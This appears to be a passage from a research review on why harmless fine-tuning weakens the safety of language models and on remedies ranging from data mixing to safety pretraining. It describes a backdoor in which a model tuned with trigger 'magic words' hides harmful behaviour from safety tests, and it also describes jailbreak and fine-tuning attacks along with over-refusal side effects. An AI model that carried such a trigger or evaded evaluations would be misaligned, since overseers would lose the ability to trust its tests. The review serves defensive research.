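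The theorem assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once, in proportion to their size. Real training happens in stages, and a company tuning a chat model doesn't retrain it on the corpus. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Even if these assumptions held, the result depends only on the amount of new data, not its content, so it can't explain why Llama 2 had a far lower attack success rate after tuning on ORCA than after tuning on Dolly in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

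Ji and colleagues tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models tuned on more safe examples lost their safety faster at first. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the later data directly taught unsafe behaviour, so these experiments don't show that harmless data has the same effect.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for elasticity by tuning two chat models on harmless data. They used 3,000 Dolly examples with the largest gradients, 3,000 with gradients near the median, or 3,000 chosen at random. Tuning raised the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 2.1% to 18.4% with the largest gradients, 12.7% with random examples and 5.8% with gradients near the median. The examples with the largest gradients also left each model's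 predictions closest to those of its base model and furthest from those of the original chat model.

Elasticity predicts this return towards the base model, but the return was only partial. Llama 3.1's divergence from its base model was 0.51 after tuning on the examples with the largest gradients and 0.68 after tuning on those with middling ones. Its divergence from the original chat model was at most 0.14. Bach and colleagues also found that examples with large gradients tended to require very short answers, whereas chat models give long ones. Learning to answer briefly could account for some of the movement towards the base model.

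Researchers checked whether the largest gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back toward the base model's. In some parts of the final layer, the largest gradients pointed this way slightly more than medium-sized ones did, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. They found no such effect in the middle layers.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that the pull also depends on how varied the safety data is. In the simplest version of their theory, its strength is

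$$R = -p_+ \sum_i q_+(i)^2 + p_- \sum_i q_-(i)^2$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances of a safe and an unsafe answer, and $q_+(i)$ and $q_-(i)$ are the chances that an answer of each kind continues with token $i$. A negative $R$ pulls the model away from safety. Suppose the model answers safely 95% of the time. If every refusal begins with the same token, the first term is $-0.95$. If refusals begin with ten different tokens equally often, it is $-0.095$. Uniform refusals are therefore easier to lose.

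To test this, Huang and colleagues trained base models on ordinary instruction data, then on safety data with one of four levels of variety, and finally on Alpaca. Among equally safe models, those trained on less varied refusals lost them faster. The researchers could not measure the forces directly, so they describe the result only as consistent with their theory. They also used base models that they had lightly tuned themselves, so the effect may differ in a commercial chat model.

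Another of their results is hard to explain by elasticity alone. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the safety score returned to its starting value, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training in the first round learned faster when it was repeated. If the reversal had returned them to their pretrained state, the earlier training should have given them no advantage.

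### Which explanations fit together

Several of these explanations are compatible because they describe different parts of the process. The risk scores identify the examples that weaken safety most, drift describes how their effects add up, and routing describes where in the model the resulting change occurs. Safety offsets describe one thing the model could learn that would cause the drift. A support chatbot's training data could weaken its refusals in all of these ways at once.

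Some of these explanations are inconsistent with each other. Gradient conflict can't be a necessary cause if the examples with the least conflict still break safety. The bending path is also hard to reconcile with the risk scores, because a score based on a single training step should be a poor predictor of the damage if harmless gradients start out perpendicular to the safety directions.

Wang and colleagues' results partly resolve this, because their scores worked best when calculated at altered weights where safety was already fragile. When they calculated the scores at a less sensitive point, the attack success rate for the riskiest group dropped from 71.3% to 38.4% and the ranking was no longer in order. That fits Springer and colleagues' view that the dangerous directions change during training. But a bending path should start slowly, and the drift towards danger was fast from the beginning.

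The explanations also differ on how much the content of the pretraining corpus matters. Elasticity implies that it matters a great deal, because a model that reverts towards a cleaner corpus should behave less harmfully. Ji and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining, so they didn't test this. Routing implies that content matters less, because a model that stops refusing can do only the harm it is capable of, and that capability depends only partly on the corpus. The bending path, general drift and safety offsets don't require any harmful text in the corpus. A model that follows instructions but no longer refuses may try to fulfil a harmful request even if it was never trained on anything similar.

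Some evidence suggests that what remains in a model's weights affects how much harmless data weakens its safety. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary chat models with copies that had some weights pruned, or deleted. After tuning on Dolly, Llama 3.1 had a harmfulness score of 0.300 and its pruned copy 0.036. The gap was smaller for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned. However, pruning a finished model differs from removing text from its training data, and it may disable skills that the model could have learned from harmless text.

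A direct test would take two base models whose training corpora differ only in their harmful text, give both the same safety tuning, and then fine-tune both on the same harmless data. Elasticity predicts that the model with the cleaner corpus would lose less of its safety. If general drift is the main cause, both models should comply with harmful requests about equally often, though the answers from the model with the cleaner corpus might be less useful to a criminal.

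## Keeping or restoring safety in later tuning

A company can try to protect a chat model's safety without knowing exactly why harmless data weakens it. It can change the data or the training procedure, repair the model afterwards, or correct the model's answers as it writes them. Most tests of these remedies use deliberately harmful tuning data, so there is less evidence on how well they would protect a model tuned on ordinary support conversations.

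### Changing the data

The simplest remedy is to mix refusals into the tuning data, as Bianchi and colleagues did with a model that had never had safety tuning. Qi and colleagues added refusals from that study to the Alpaca dataset and tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mix. OpenAI had already tuned that model for safety, and its harmfulness rate was 5.5% before they tuned it on Alpaca.

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | None | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
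|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate after tuning | 31.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% | 22.1% |
| Share of the increase prevented | – | 38% | 46% | 37% |

The best mixture therefore prevented slightly less than half of the increase:

$$\frac{31.8 - 19.7}{31.8 - 5.5} = \frac{12.1}{26.3} \approx 46\%$$

Adding more examples did not consistently help, but the test had only 330 requests, so the differences between the three mixtures could be due to chance. Even 1,000 refusals make up only about 2% of the combined data.

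Mixing worked better against deliberately harmful data. Tuning on 100 harmful examples gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a harmfulness rate of 91.8%, and adding 100 refusals cut this to 23.0%. Refusals made up half of that dataset, so their share may matter more than their number. Mixing did not restore the model's original level of safety in any of the tests. Qi and colleagues expected this, because OpenAI had used RLHF to make the model safe, while the added examples only gave it refusals to imitate.

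Any company that prepares its own data can add refusals to it, and a hosted service can add them to every customer's data. For open models, Qi and colleagues suggest training software that adds refusals by default, though a user could switch this off. Qi and colleagues did not measure how the added refusals affect a model's usefulness. Too many refusals made Bianchi and colleagues' model overcautious, so a company should also test its model on harmless requests.

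The choice of safety examples also matters. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested mixing safety data into four datasets that cause emergent misalignment. Adding more unselected safety data always reduced misalignment but made the model's answers less coherent. When the safety data was carefully selected, adding as little as 5% worked well and kept the answers coherent.

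If the tuning data contains harmful examples, a company can try to remove them. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared removal with three other remedies. They made LLaMA 7B safe, then tuned it on a mixture of useful tasks and biased or toxic text. The table shows how biased or toxic the model became (0 is best) and how well it did on a reading-comprehension task it was supposed to learn.

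| | Bias | Task score | Toxicity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new data | 0.00 | 45.7 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| After the new data, no remedy | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| Safe examples mixed in | 0.41 | 79.3 | 0.43 | 76.2 |
| Harmful examples filtered out | 0.08 | 83.1 | 0.11 | 77.8 |
| Safety tuning afterwards | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |
| Safety instruction at time of use | 0.10 | 82.6 | 0.29 | 76.4 |

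Mixing did little here, while filtering prevented most of the harm and slightly improved the task score. To filter the data, Zhao and colleagues train a trial copy of the model on all of it, then give that copy some safety tuning. They discard the examples the copy has largely forgotten and train a fresh copy on the rest. This requires two extra training runs, and the filter was less accurate on harmful conversations than on biased or toxic text. It also can't help a company whose data contains nothing harmful. That company could use risk scores for individual examples to find harmless ones likely to weaken safety.

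### Constraining the training

Tuning an adapter instead of all the weights limits how much a model can change. Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, which trains all the weights but favours settings where small further changes would barely affect the loss. After tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ASAM cut Qwen2.5's attack success rate from 63.6% to 32.7%. After 5,000 examples, the rate was 60.3% with ASAM and 57.9% without it. Llama 3.1's results were worse after 100 examples, and the benefit had also almost disappeared by 5,000.

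Another option is to add a KL divergence penalty, which keeps the tuned model's output close to the original's. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, this reduced emergent misalignment, but the model also learned less of the new task. The result depended heavily on the penalty's strength. The new task in this test was to give bad answers on a narrow subject, so the penalty might interfere less with learning a harmless task.

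Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, keep refusal in the training objective throughout. Their method, SafeHold, appeared in November 2026 and is meant for models that write code. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Before tuning, it records the original model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to each request. Every update then minimises

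$$L = L_{\text{data}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{first}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{refusal}}$$

$L_{\text{data}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, $L_{\text{first}}$ measures how far the first-token probabilities have moved from the recorded ones, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the loss on the whole refusal. Training changes only the weights of a LoRA adapter.

Tian and colleagues tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with answers that fulfilled them. They then tested the models on three sets of requests for malicious code.

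| Version | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original models | 52.0% |
| Tuned without protection | 95.1% |
| With $L_{\text{first}}$ only | 71.9% |
| With $L_{\text{first}}$ and the refusal's first token | 61.7% |
| With $L_{\text{refusal}}$ only | 43.3% |
| SafeHold | 23.1% |

The best of five rival methods, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data, reached a rate of 47.4%. A method that hardens the model before the customer tunes it barely helped, with a rate of 93.9%. SafeHold made the models considerably safer than they were originally, so it must have taught them some new refusals as well as protecting old ones. The gain from training on the whole refusal fits the evidence that ordinary safety tuning mostly affects the start of an answer.

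The models apparently lost no usefulness. They solved 48.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 42.0% for the originals and 38.2% for the unprotected versions. They refused only 2.7% of harmless prompts, while the unprotected versions refused 59%. The 59% figure is strange because the unprotected versions also fulfilled 95% of requests for malicious code. Another team therefore needs to confirm the usefulness figures.

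The results are also sensitive to the settings. In all five models, both halving and doubling the weight on $L_{\text{refusal}}$ raised the attack success rate. For DeepSeek-Coder, it rose from 34.8% to 69.7% with half the weight and to 59.2% with double the weight. A provider would probably have to find good settings for each new model.

Tian and colleagues designed SafeHold for hosted services, where an attacker controls the data but not the training. A well-meaning company could add the same terms when tuning an open model, but an attacker who has the weights would leave them out. The main tests used only harmful tuning data, so they don't show how much SafeHold would help a company tuning on support conversations.

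### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions in the training data but not the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to every training prompt, then omit that request when people use the model. If the prompt asks for an abusive reply, the model can learn to produce one by following the instruction, without becoming more abusive in general.

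In one test, Wichers and colleagues tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. For comparison, they tuned a model on the same replies with ordinary prompts and gave it a safety instruction only in use. Four of the five inoculation prompts led to lower harassment scores than the comparison model's, and to slightly more persuasive replies. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation tool, did not lower the scores. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a harassing one.

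Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt that most strongly brings out the bad behaviour in the model before training. On the Reddit data, how strongly a prompt did this had a correlation of 0.69 with how well it worked. This is only a rough guide, because small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In a test on flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than telling it to "respond as if" the solution was correct.

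The method needs no extra computing power, and anyone who can edit their training prompts can use it, including customers of a hosted service. It would suit a team like Cima and colleagues, who wanted replies that sounded like Reddit without the abuse. But it has several limits:

- The developer has to know about the bad behaviour in advance.
- Early experiments suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.
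- Two of the six models tested became more likely to misbehave when a user explicitly asked them to.
- Using these prompts on clean data did no significant damage to the tasks themselves, but the model trained on Reddit data became worse at following instructions.

The Reddit test used a base model, so it measured how well the method stops a model from learning abuse, but not whether a chat model keeps its existing refusals. A company with clean support conversations would struggle to use the method, because it involves asking for the bad behaviour in the training answers, and the company's answers contain none.

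### Repairing the model afterwards

A company can also tune first and add more safety tuning later. Guo and colleagues found that this takes very little data. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in models tuned on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. For Llama 3.1, most scores on general knowledge and reading tests changed by less than four percentage points, but one reading score fell by 10.6 points. These tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so some of the repaired models may have become overcautious.

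Zhao and colleagues measured what a model forgets during such a repair by comparing how closely its output matched each training example before and after the safety tuning. LLaMA 7B forgot the harmful examples much faster than the harmless ones. The gap was wider in larger models and absent in the smallest, a GPT-2 with 334 million parameters. It also disappeared when the safety data dealt with a different kind of harm from the harmful examples. Training a model to refuse criminal requests may therefore not remove racist stereotypes.

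The model still forgot some of what the company wanted it to learn. In the bias experiment, tuning had raised the task score from 45.7 to 82.4, and the repair lowered it to 75.7. The share of the improvement lost was

$$\frac{82.4 - 75.7}{82.4 - 45.7} = \frac{6.7}{36.7} \approx 18\%$$

The same calculation for the toxicity experiment gives 28%.

The training method also affects the result. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made models unsafe with harmful data and then tried to repair them in six ways. DPO generally restored safety best, but it caused the largest loss of usefulness. Extra safety tuning can also harm a model that is already safe. Gemma 2 had resisted most of the harmful tuning, and several of the repair methods made it less safe than it was before the repair. One possible reason is that the preferred answers in preference data are sometimes still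 harmful, though less so than the alternatives.

A company that discovers errors in its tuning data might correct them and continue training. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They caused emergent misalignment by tuning the models on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tuned the same models on correct answers or secure code. They gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten answers to each, and scored only the most harmful of the ten, from 0 to 1.

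| Average harmfulness | Original | After bad data | After corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, all three sizes | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia, largest model | – | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Code, all three sizes | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code, smallest model | – | 0.21 | 0.23 |

On average, the corrected data undid less than half of the damage. The largest model recovered most of its safety after the trivia training, while the smallest didn't recover at all after the code training. The corrected data contained no refusals, which may be why it worked less well than Guo and colleagues' safety examples, although the damage was also different. A company that still has the original model would do better to retrain that model on the corrected data.

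### Whether a repair lasts

Zhao and colleagues tested repairs over many rounds. They trained LLaMA 7B for 2,000 steps on data that included biased examples, then for 2,000 steps on unbiased ones, and kept alternating. Each return to the biased data made the model biased again almost immediately, and its bias after the biased rounds grew over the experiment. By the definitions used here, the repair had suppressed the bias without removing it. Filtering the data before each round kept bias much lower throughout.

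Zhang and colleagues put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of harmful tuning, each followed by repair. Every repair worked well, but the share of unsafe answers left afterwards rose gradually over the rounds, and the model became slightly less useful. The harmful tuning also became less effective with each round, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it became more effective. The two teams studied different models, harms and training methods, any of which could explain the difference.

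Both experiments used harmful data in every round, so they don't directly show whether ordinary tuning undoes a repair, but it probably does. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 100 Alpaca examples undid the effect of 256 extra refusals, so a repair that used only ten or fifty is unlikely to last longer. If the software company adds new conversations every month, it should plan to repair the model each time, preferably as the last step before release.

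### Correcting the model while it runs

The easiest remedy at the time of use is to add a safety instruction to the prompt. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, this cut bias from 0.57 to 0.10 without hurting task performance, but it only reduced toxicity from 0.45 to 0.29. It also became less effective with more rounds of biased tuning.

Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, use a second, safer model to steer a specialised one. Their method, CREST, doesn't change either model's weights. It first uses 100 prompts to learn how to translate the second model's internal states into those of the specialised model. For each request, it then works as follows:

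1. The specialised model writes a short opening, 15 tokens long for code and maths.
2. CREST compares the model's internal state with examples of safe and unsafe answers. If the opening seems safe, the model continues normally.
3. If it seems unsafe, the second model reads the request with a safety instruction in front, and separately reads the opening. The difference between its two internal states gives a direction towards safety.
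4. CREST adds this direction to the specialised model's state while it writes the next 50 tokens, after which the model continues alone.

The added push is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\rho\,W d$$

where $h$ is the specialised model's internal state, $d$ is the direction from the second model, and $W$ translates it. The number $\rho$ is the typical size of such a state, and $\alpha$ is larger when the opening looks more dangerous.

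Gan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to steer three specialised models. A coding model's share of insecure code fell from 18% to 14%, a difference of about 14 among the 351 test prompts. A maths model's rate of safe responses rose from 92% to 96%, and a medical model's stayed at 99%. The improvements are small, and insecure code is a different problem from compliance with harmful requests. An older method that replaces individual words did about as well on maths and medicine.

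CREST's clearest advantage is speed, as it made answers take 1.3 times as long, compared with seven times for the word-replacement method. Steering changed scores on coding, maths and medical tests by about one percentage point or less. However, even without steering, the coding model solved only 23% of HumanEval problems in this setup, whereas Tian and colleagues measured 68% for the same model. Because the coding test captured so little of the model's ability, it could have missed a real loss.

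The method requires access to both models' internal states, so a company could use it on an open model it runs itself, but customers of most hosted services could not. Gan and colleagues did not test it against jailbreaks.

### Testing again after every change

None of these remedies is reliable enough for a company to skip testing. Qi and colleagues recommend testing the model on a broad set of harmful requests after each fine-tuning and not releasing it if it fails. If the company uses a safety instruction or steering, the test should include it, since the model's behaviour no longer depends on its weights alone.

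A perfect score on a few hundred requests still leaves room for rare failures. If a model would fulfil one in every 500 harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all 330 of Qi and colleagues' requests is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{500}\right)^{330} \approx 52\%$$

A service that receives thousands of harmful requests would then see several failures that the test had a roughly even chance of missing.

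Checking only the start of each answer is also risky. Tian and colleagues tuned a coding model on harmful data, then looked at 32 requests for which it was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. The model went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them. Keyword matching would have counted those answers as safe.

A company also cannot rely on a model's self-reports. After the trivia repair, Vaugrante and colleagues asked the GPT-4.1 models which actions they would prefer in various situations. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the harmful option, the models' average score fell from 0.92 to 0.09, but their answers to provocative prompts still had an average harmfulness of 0.43.

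Someone who wants to hide harmful tuning can make the model pass a safety test. Qi and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three "magic words", together with 100 ordinary refusals. The tuned model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on plain requests, not far above the original 1.8%, but 63.3% when the three words were added. A company that doesn't know the words is very unlikely to find them by testing, so it also needs to know who supplied its tuning data.

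## Changing the pretraining data instead

The remedies so far all start from a finished chat model. A developer that pretrains its own model can instead change the corpus by removing harmful text, rewriting it, labelling it, or keeping some so that the model learns to recognise it. Removal is the most common choice and works well against dangerous knowledge, but experiments since 2025 suggest that it does little against toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, and may make them worse.

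### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. Two classifiers gave each web page a harm score from 0 to 5, and the researchers used the higher of the two. They then made four changes to the corpus:

- They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context about the harm. In one example of this rewriting, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
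- They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and gives a reason.
- They turned those dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson without the conversation.
- They inserted a special warning token into harmful text, at 5% of positions chosen at random.

The warning token is a form of conditional pretraining, in which the model learns to associate text with a label. If the label comes before the text, a user can later put the "harmless" label in the prompt to ask for harmless text. If the model learns to predict the label, the probability it gives to the label can be used to detect harmful text. Maini and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Korbak and colleagues on models with about 100 million parameters, in which conditional pretraining led to less toxic output than tuning after pretraining.

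To use the detector, the researchers wrote a decoding method called SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. Before that final choice, SafeBeam calculates how likely the warning token is to come next after each candidate, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. If four hypothetical candidates had warning probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.01, SafeBeam would drop the first two, even if they were the most fluent. It always keeps half of the candidates, even if all of them are harmful.

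### A lower starting point

All the models then went through the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals. The models with the warning token also got a few tagged examples at this stage. Finally, the researchers tuned every model on GSM8K, the harmless set of school maths problems.

| Attack success rate | Base model | After safety tuning | After GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
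| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

After safety tuning, the three versions were almost equally safe. A developer who stopped testing at that point would have seen no benefit from changing the corpus. After the maths tuning, the model with standard pretraining complied with far more harmful requests than the other two.

Maini and colleagues describe the increase for their own models as marginal, which fits the SafeBeam version better than the one with ordinary decoding, whose rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Their headline drop from 38.8% to about 8% combines 15.8 points from changing the corpus with 14.7 from SafeBeam. Anyone who downloads the model and uses ordinary decoding gets only the reduction from the corpus change.

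The table can also show whether safety pretraining makes the later safety tuning more durable. The share of the safety-tuning gain that the maths tuning destroyed is

$$\frac{\text{ASR after GSM8K} - \text{ASR after safety tuning}}{\text{ASR of base model} - \text{ASR after safety tuning}}$$

Safety tuning had lowered compliance by 42.5 points in the model with standard pretraining, and 37.2 of those points, or about 88%, were lost. The model with safety pretraining lost 22.3 of 28.1 points, or about 79%. Each model's compliance ended five or six points below that of its own base model. The main advantage of safety pretraining therefore seems to be that the model falls back to a lower level of compliance. There is much less evidence that its refusals are harder to undo.

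Both percentages are rough because they depend on comparing scores across columns, such as 44.1% with 38.8%, and the researchers tested the base and chat models on different prompts. A base model doesn't answer requests reliably, so they gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete, and gave the chat models direct requests from four standard sets. Models within the same column can be compared safely.

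The safety-pretrained model and the ordinary one had similar scores on standard benchmarks. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one.

### Keeping only the safest pages

Maini and colleagues also added their changes one at a time and measured each model after the maths tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
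|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 23.0% |

Surprisingly, removing every page with any sign of harm (second row) made the final model comply more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model which has never met harmful text can't learn how to respond to it. The last row is less certain than the others because the paper's text gives 20.0% and its chart gives 23.0%. Maini and colleagues also attribute the largest gain to moral education, but rewriting and refusals each helped more, whichever figure is correct.

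This comparison comes close to the test that would distinguish elasticity from general drift. If a model simply drifted back towards the content of its corpus, the one with the cleanest corpus should have ended up safest, but it didn't. A pull back towards the base model remains possible, because a base model trained only on safe pages may itself be unsafe. Removing every page that scored above 0 also removes much ordinary writing about war, crime and medicine, so the two corpora differed in more than harmful content.

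O'Brien and colleagues used two of Maini and colleagues' models to test whether general filtering protects against harmful fine-tuning. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, but it was considerably easier to break with few-shot prompts, which show the model several examples of harmful compliance before the real request. Filtering helped slightly in one test and hurt in two others. There is fairly good evidence that filtering doesn't protect against compliance with harmful requests, but the evidence that it makes compliance worse comes from a few small models.

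### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model needs to know harmful text to avoid it, a developer might do better to include some in the pretraining data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the data. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so no model lost clean data, and trained two models on each mixture.

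Perspective scored the output on two sets of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. ToxiGen contains harmless and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups. "Steering" here means pushing the model's internal state away from a toxic direction while it writes.

| Toxicity, 0 to 100 | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
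| Base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| With an instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| With weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| After SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| After DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Adding 4chan text to the pretraining data made the base model more toxic but the tuned model less toxic. On ToxiGen, it raised the base model's score by about 8 points, from 41.4 to 49.5. After DPO, the model trained with 4chan text scored 27.5, about 11 points lower than the 38.9 of the model trained without it. Tice and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained a model on misaligned stories throughout pretraining, although the two experiments measured different kinds of harm.

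The benefit depended heavily on the tuning method. With SFT, the 4chan text lowered toxicity by only about two points on either set of prompts, so a developer that stops after SFT would have a more toxic base model and almost no benefit. More 4chan text wasn't always better. After DPO, toxicity on ToxiGen was 26.9 with 15% 4chan text and 29.3 with 20%.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by how a network stores concepts. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of them share directions. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

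$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

A concept's entanglement is its overlap with whichever other concept lies closest to the same line. If the nearest concept to toxicity is medical language, at an angle of 60 degrees, the entanglement is 0.5, and pushing the state one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from medical language. At 90 degrees, the entanglement is 0 and the push does not affect medical language. A less entangled concept is therefore easier to suppress without side effects.

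They measured entanglement only in a toy network, which had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. When they made rare patterns more common in the training data, those patterns' entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8. In the billion-parameter models, they used simple classifiers to see how well parts of the network separated toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one without, though the classifiers were especially accurate on more parts of the network. This fits the explanation but doesn't show that entanglement caused the results after DPO.

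Labelling the training texts for toxicity helped much more on one benchmark than on another. Li, Chen and colleagues tried two older methods, one that attaches a toxicity score to each text and another that states in words whether the text is toxic. On ToxiGen, the labels reduced toxicity to 22.0 and 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the clean model trained without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, the scores were 28.3 and 30.1, compared with 31.2.

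The benefit of 4chan text may also be specific to rude language. In a jailbreak test with 200 harmful requests, attacks succeeded on 80% of requests for the clean model and 82% for the model with 10% 4chan text. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A large developer would be rash to add abuse to its corpus on this evidence. These models were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 was trained on up to 5.9 trillion, and an ordinary web corpus of that size already contains a great deal of abuse. 4chan is also an unusually distinct source, which may make its style easier to learn and suppress than that of abuse scattered across ordinary sites. The researchers measured toxicity straight after tuning, so the low scores may not last through further fine-tuning.

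### Why removal works for knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success with removal because they had a different aim, which was to keep models from learning dangerous biology. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on biology papers. One version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version, which took more computing power, used a classifier to remove only the flagged documents that looked hazardous. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training.

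The filtered models are best known for resisting 10,000 steps of training on hazardous text, but the test with harmless text matters more for a company with clean data. Tuning on Wikipedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. The same tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the network's internal state on hazardous subjects.

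The contrast with toxicity fits O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against tendencies. Ten thousand support conversations don't contain the facts needed to grow a pathogen, so tuning on them can't teach the model those facts. But a model can write an insult using words that also appear in harmless text, and it needs no special facts to agree to a harmful request. The tests on Maini and colleagues' models support the hypothesis.

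Filtering dangerous facts out of the pretraining data doesn't help if the user supplies them. When O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, models trained on filtered data answered questions on dangerous biology well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but neither withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

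They also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by adding biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. Even false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Removal is probably harder when the dangerous knowledge overlaps with a skill the developer wants. A model that can write and debug complicated software may be able to work out many cyberattacks without having read about them.

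### Removing words instead of pages

Filtering whole documents discards useful text and misses hazardous passages in otherwise ordinary pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

A small classifier marks each token as medical or not, taking the words on both sides into account, since "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program. The simpler of their two methods leaves the marked tokens in the text but drops them from the loss:

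$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t (1 - m_t)\,\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. The model still receives medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. The stricter method also replaces these tokens in the input with a placeholder.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to general biology than filtering documents, and the advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an ordinary model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with placeholders in place of the filtered tokens. It needed one thirtieth to match a model trained on filtered documents. Restoring the model with placeholders to the ordinary model's level also took 13 times as much medical text as restoring a model that had undergone a leading unlearning method.

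Rathi and Radford then checked whether models with less medical knowledge were harder to control, as Maini and colleagues' explanation would suggest. They trained chat models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model with placeholders refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

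They argue that the results differ from those for toxicity because a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. Toxic text combines familiar words in hostile ways, so a model can't recognise it by looking for unfamiliar ones. Relying on this distinction also left their model poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. A developer could teach such a model to refuse a whole subject, but probably not to answer a doctor's safe questions while refusing the dangerous ones.

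### Marking hazardous sentences

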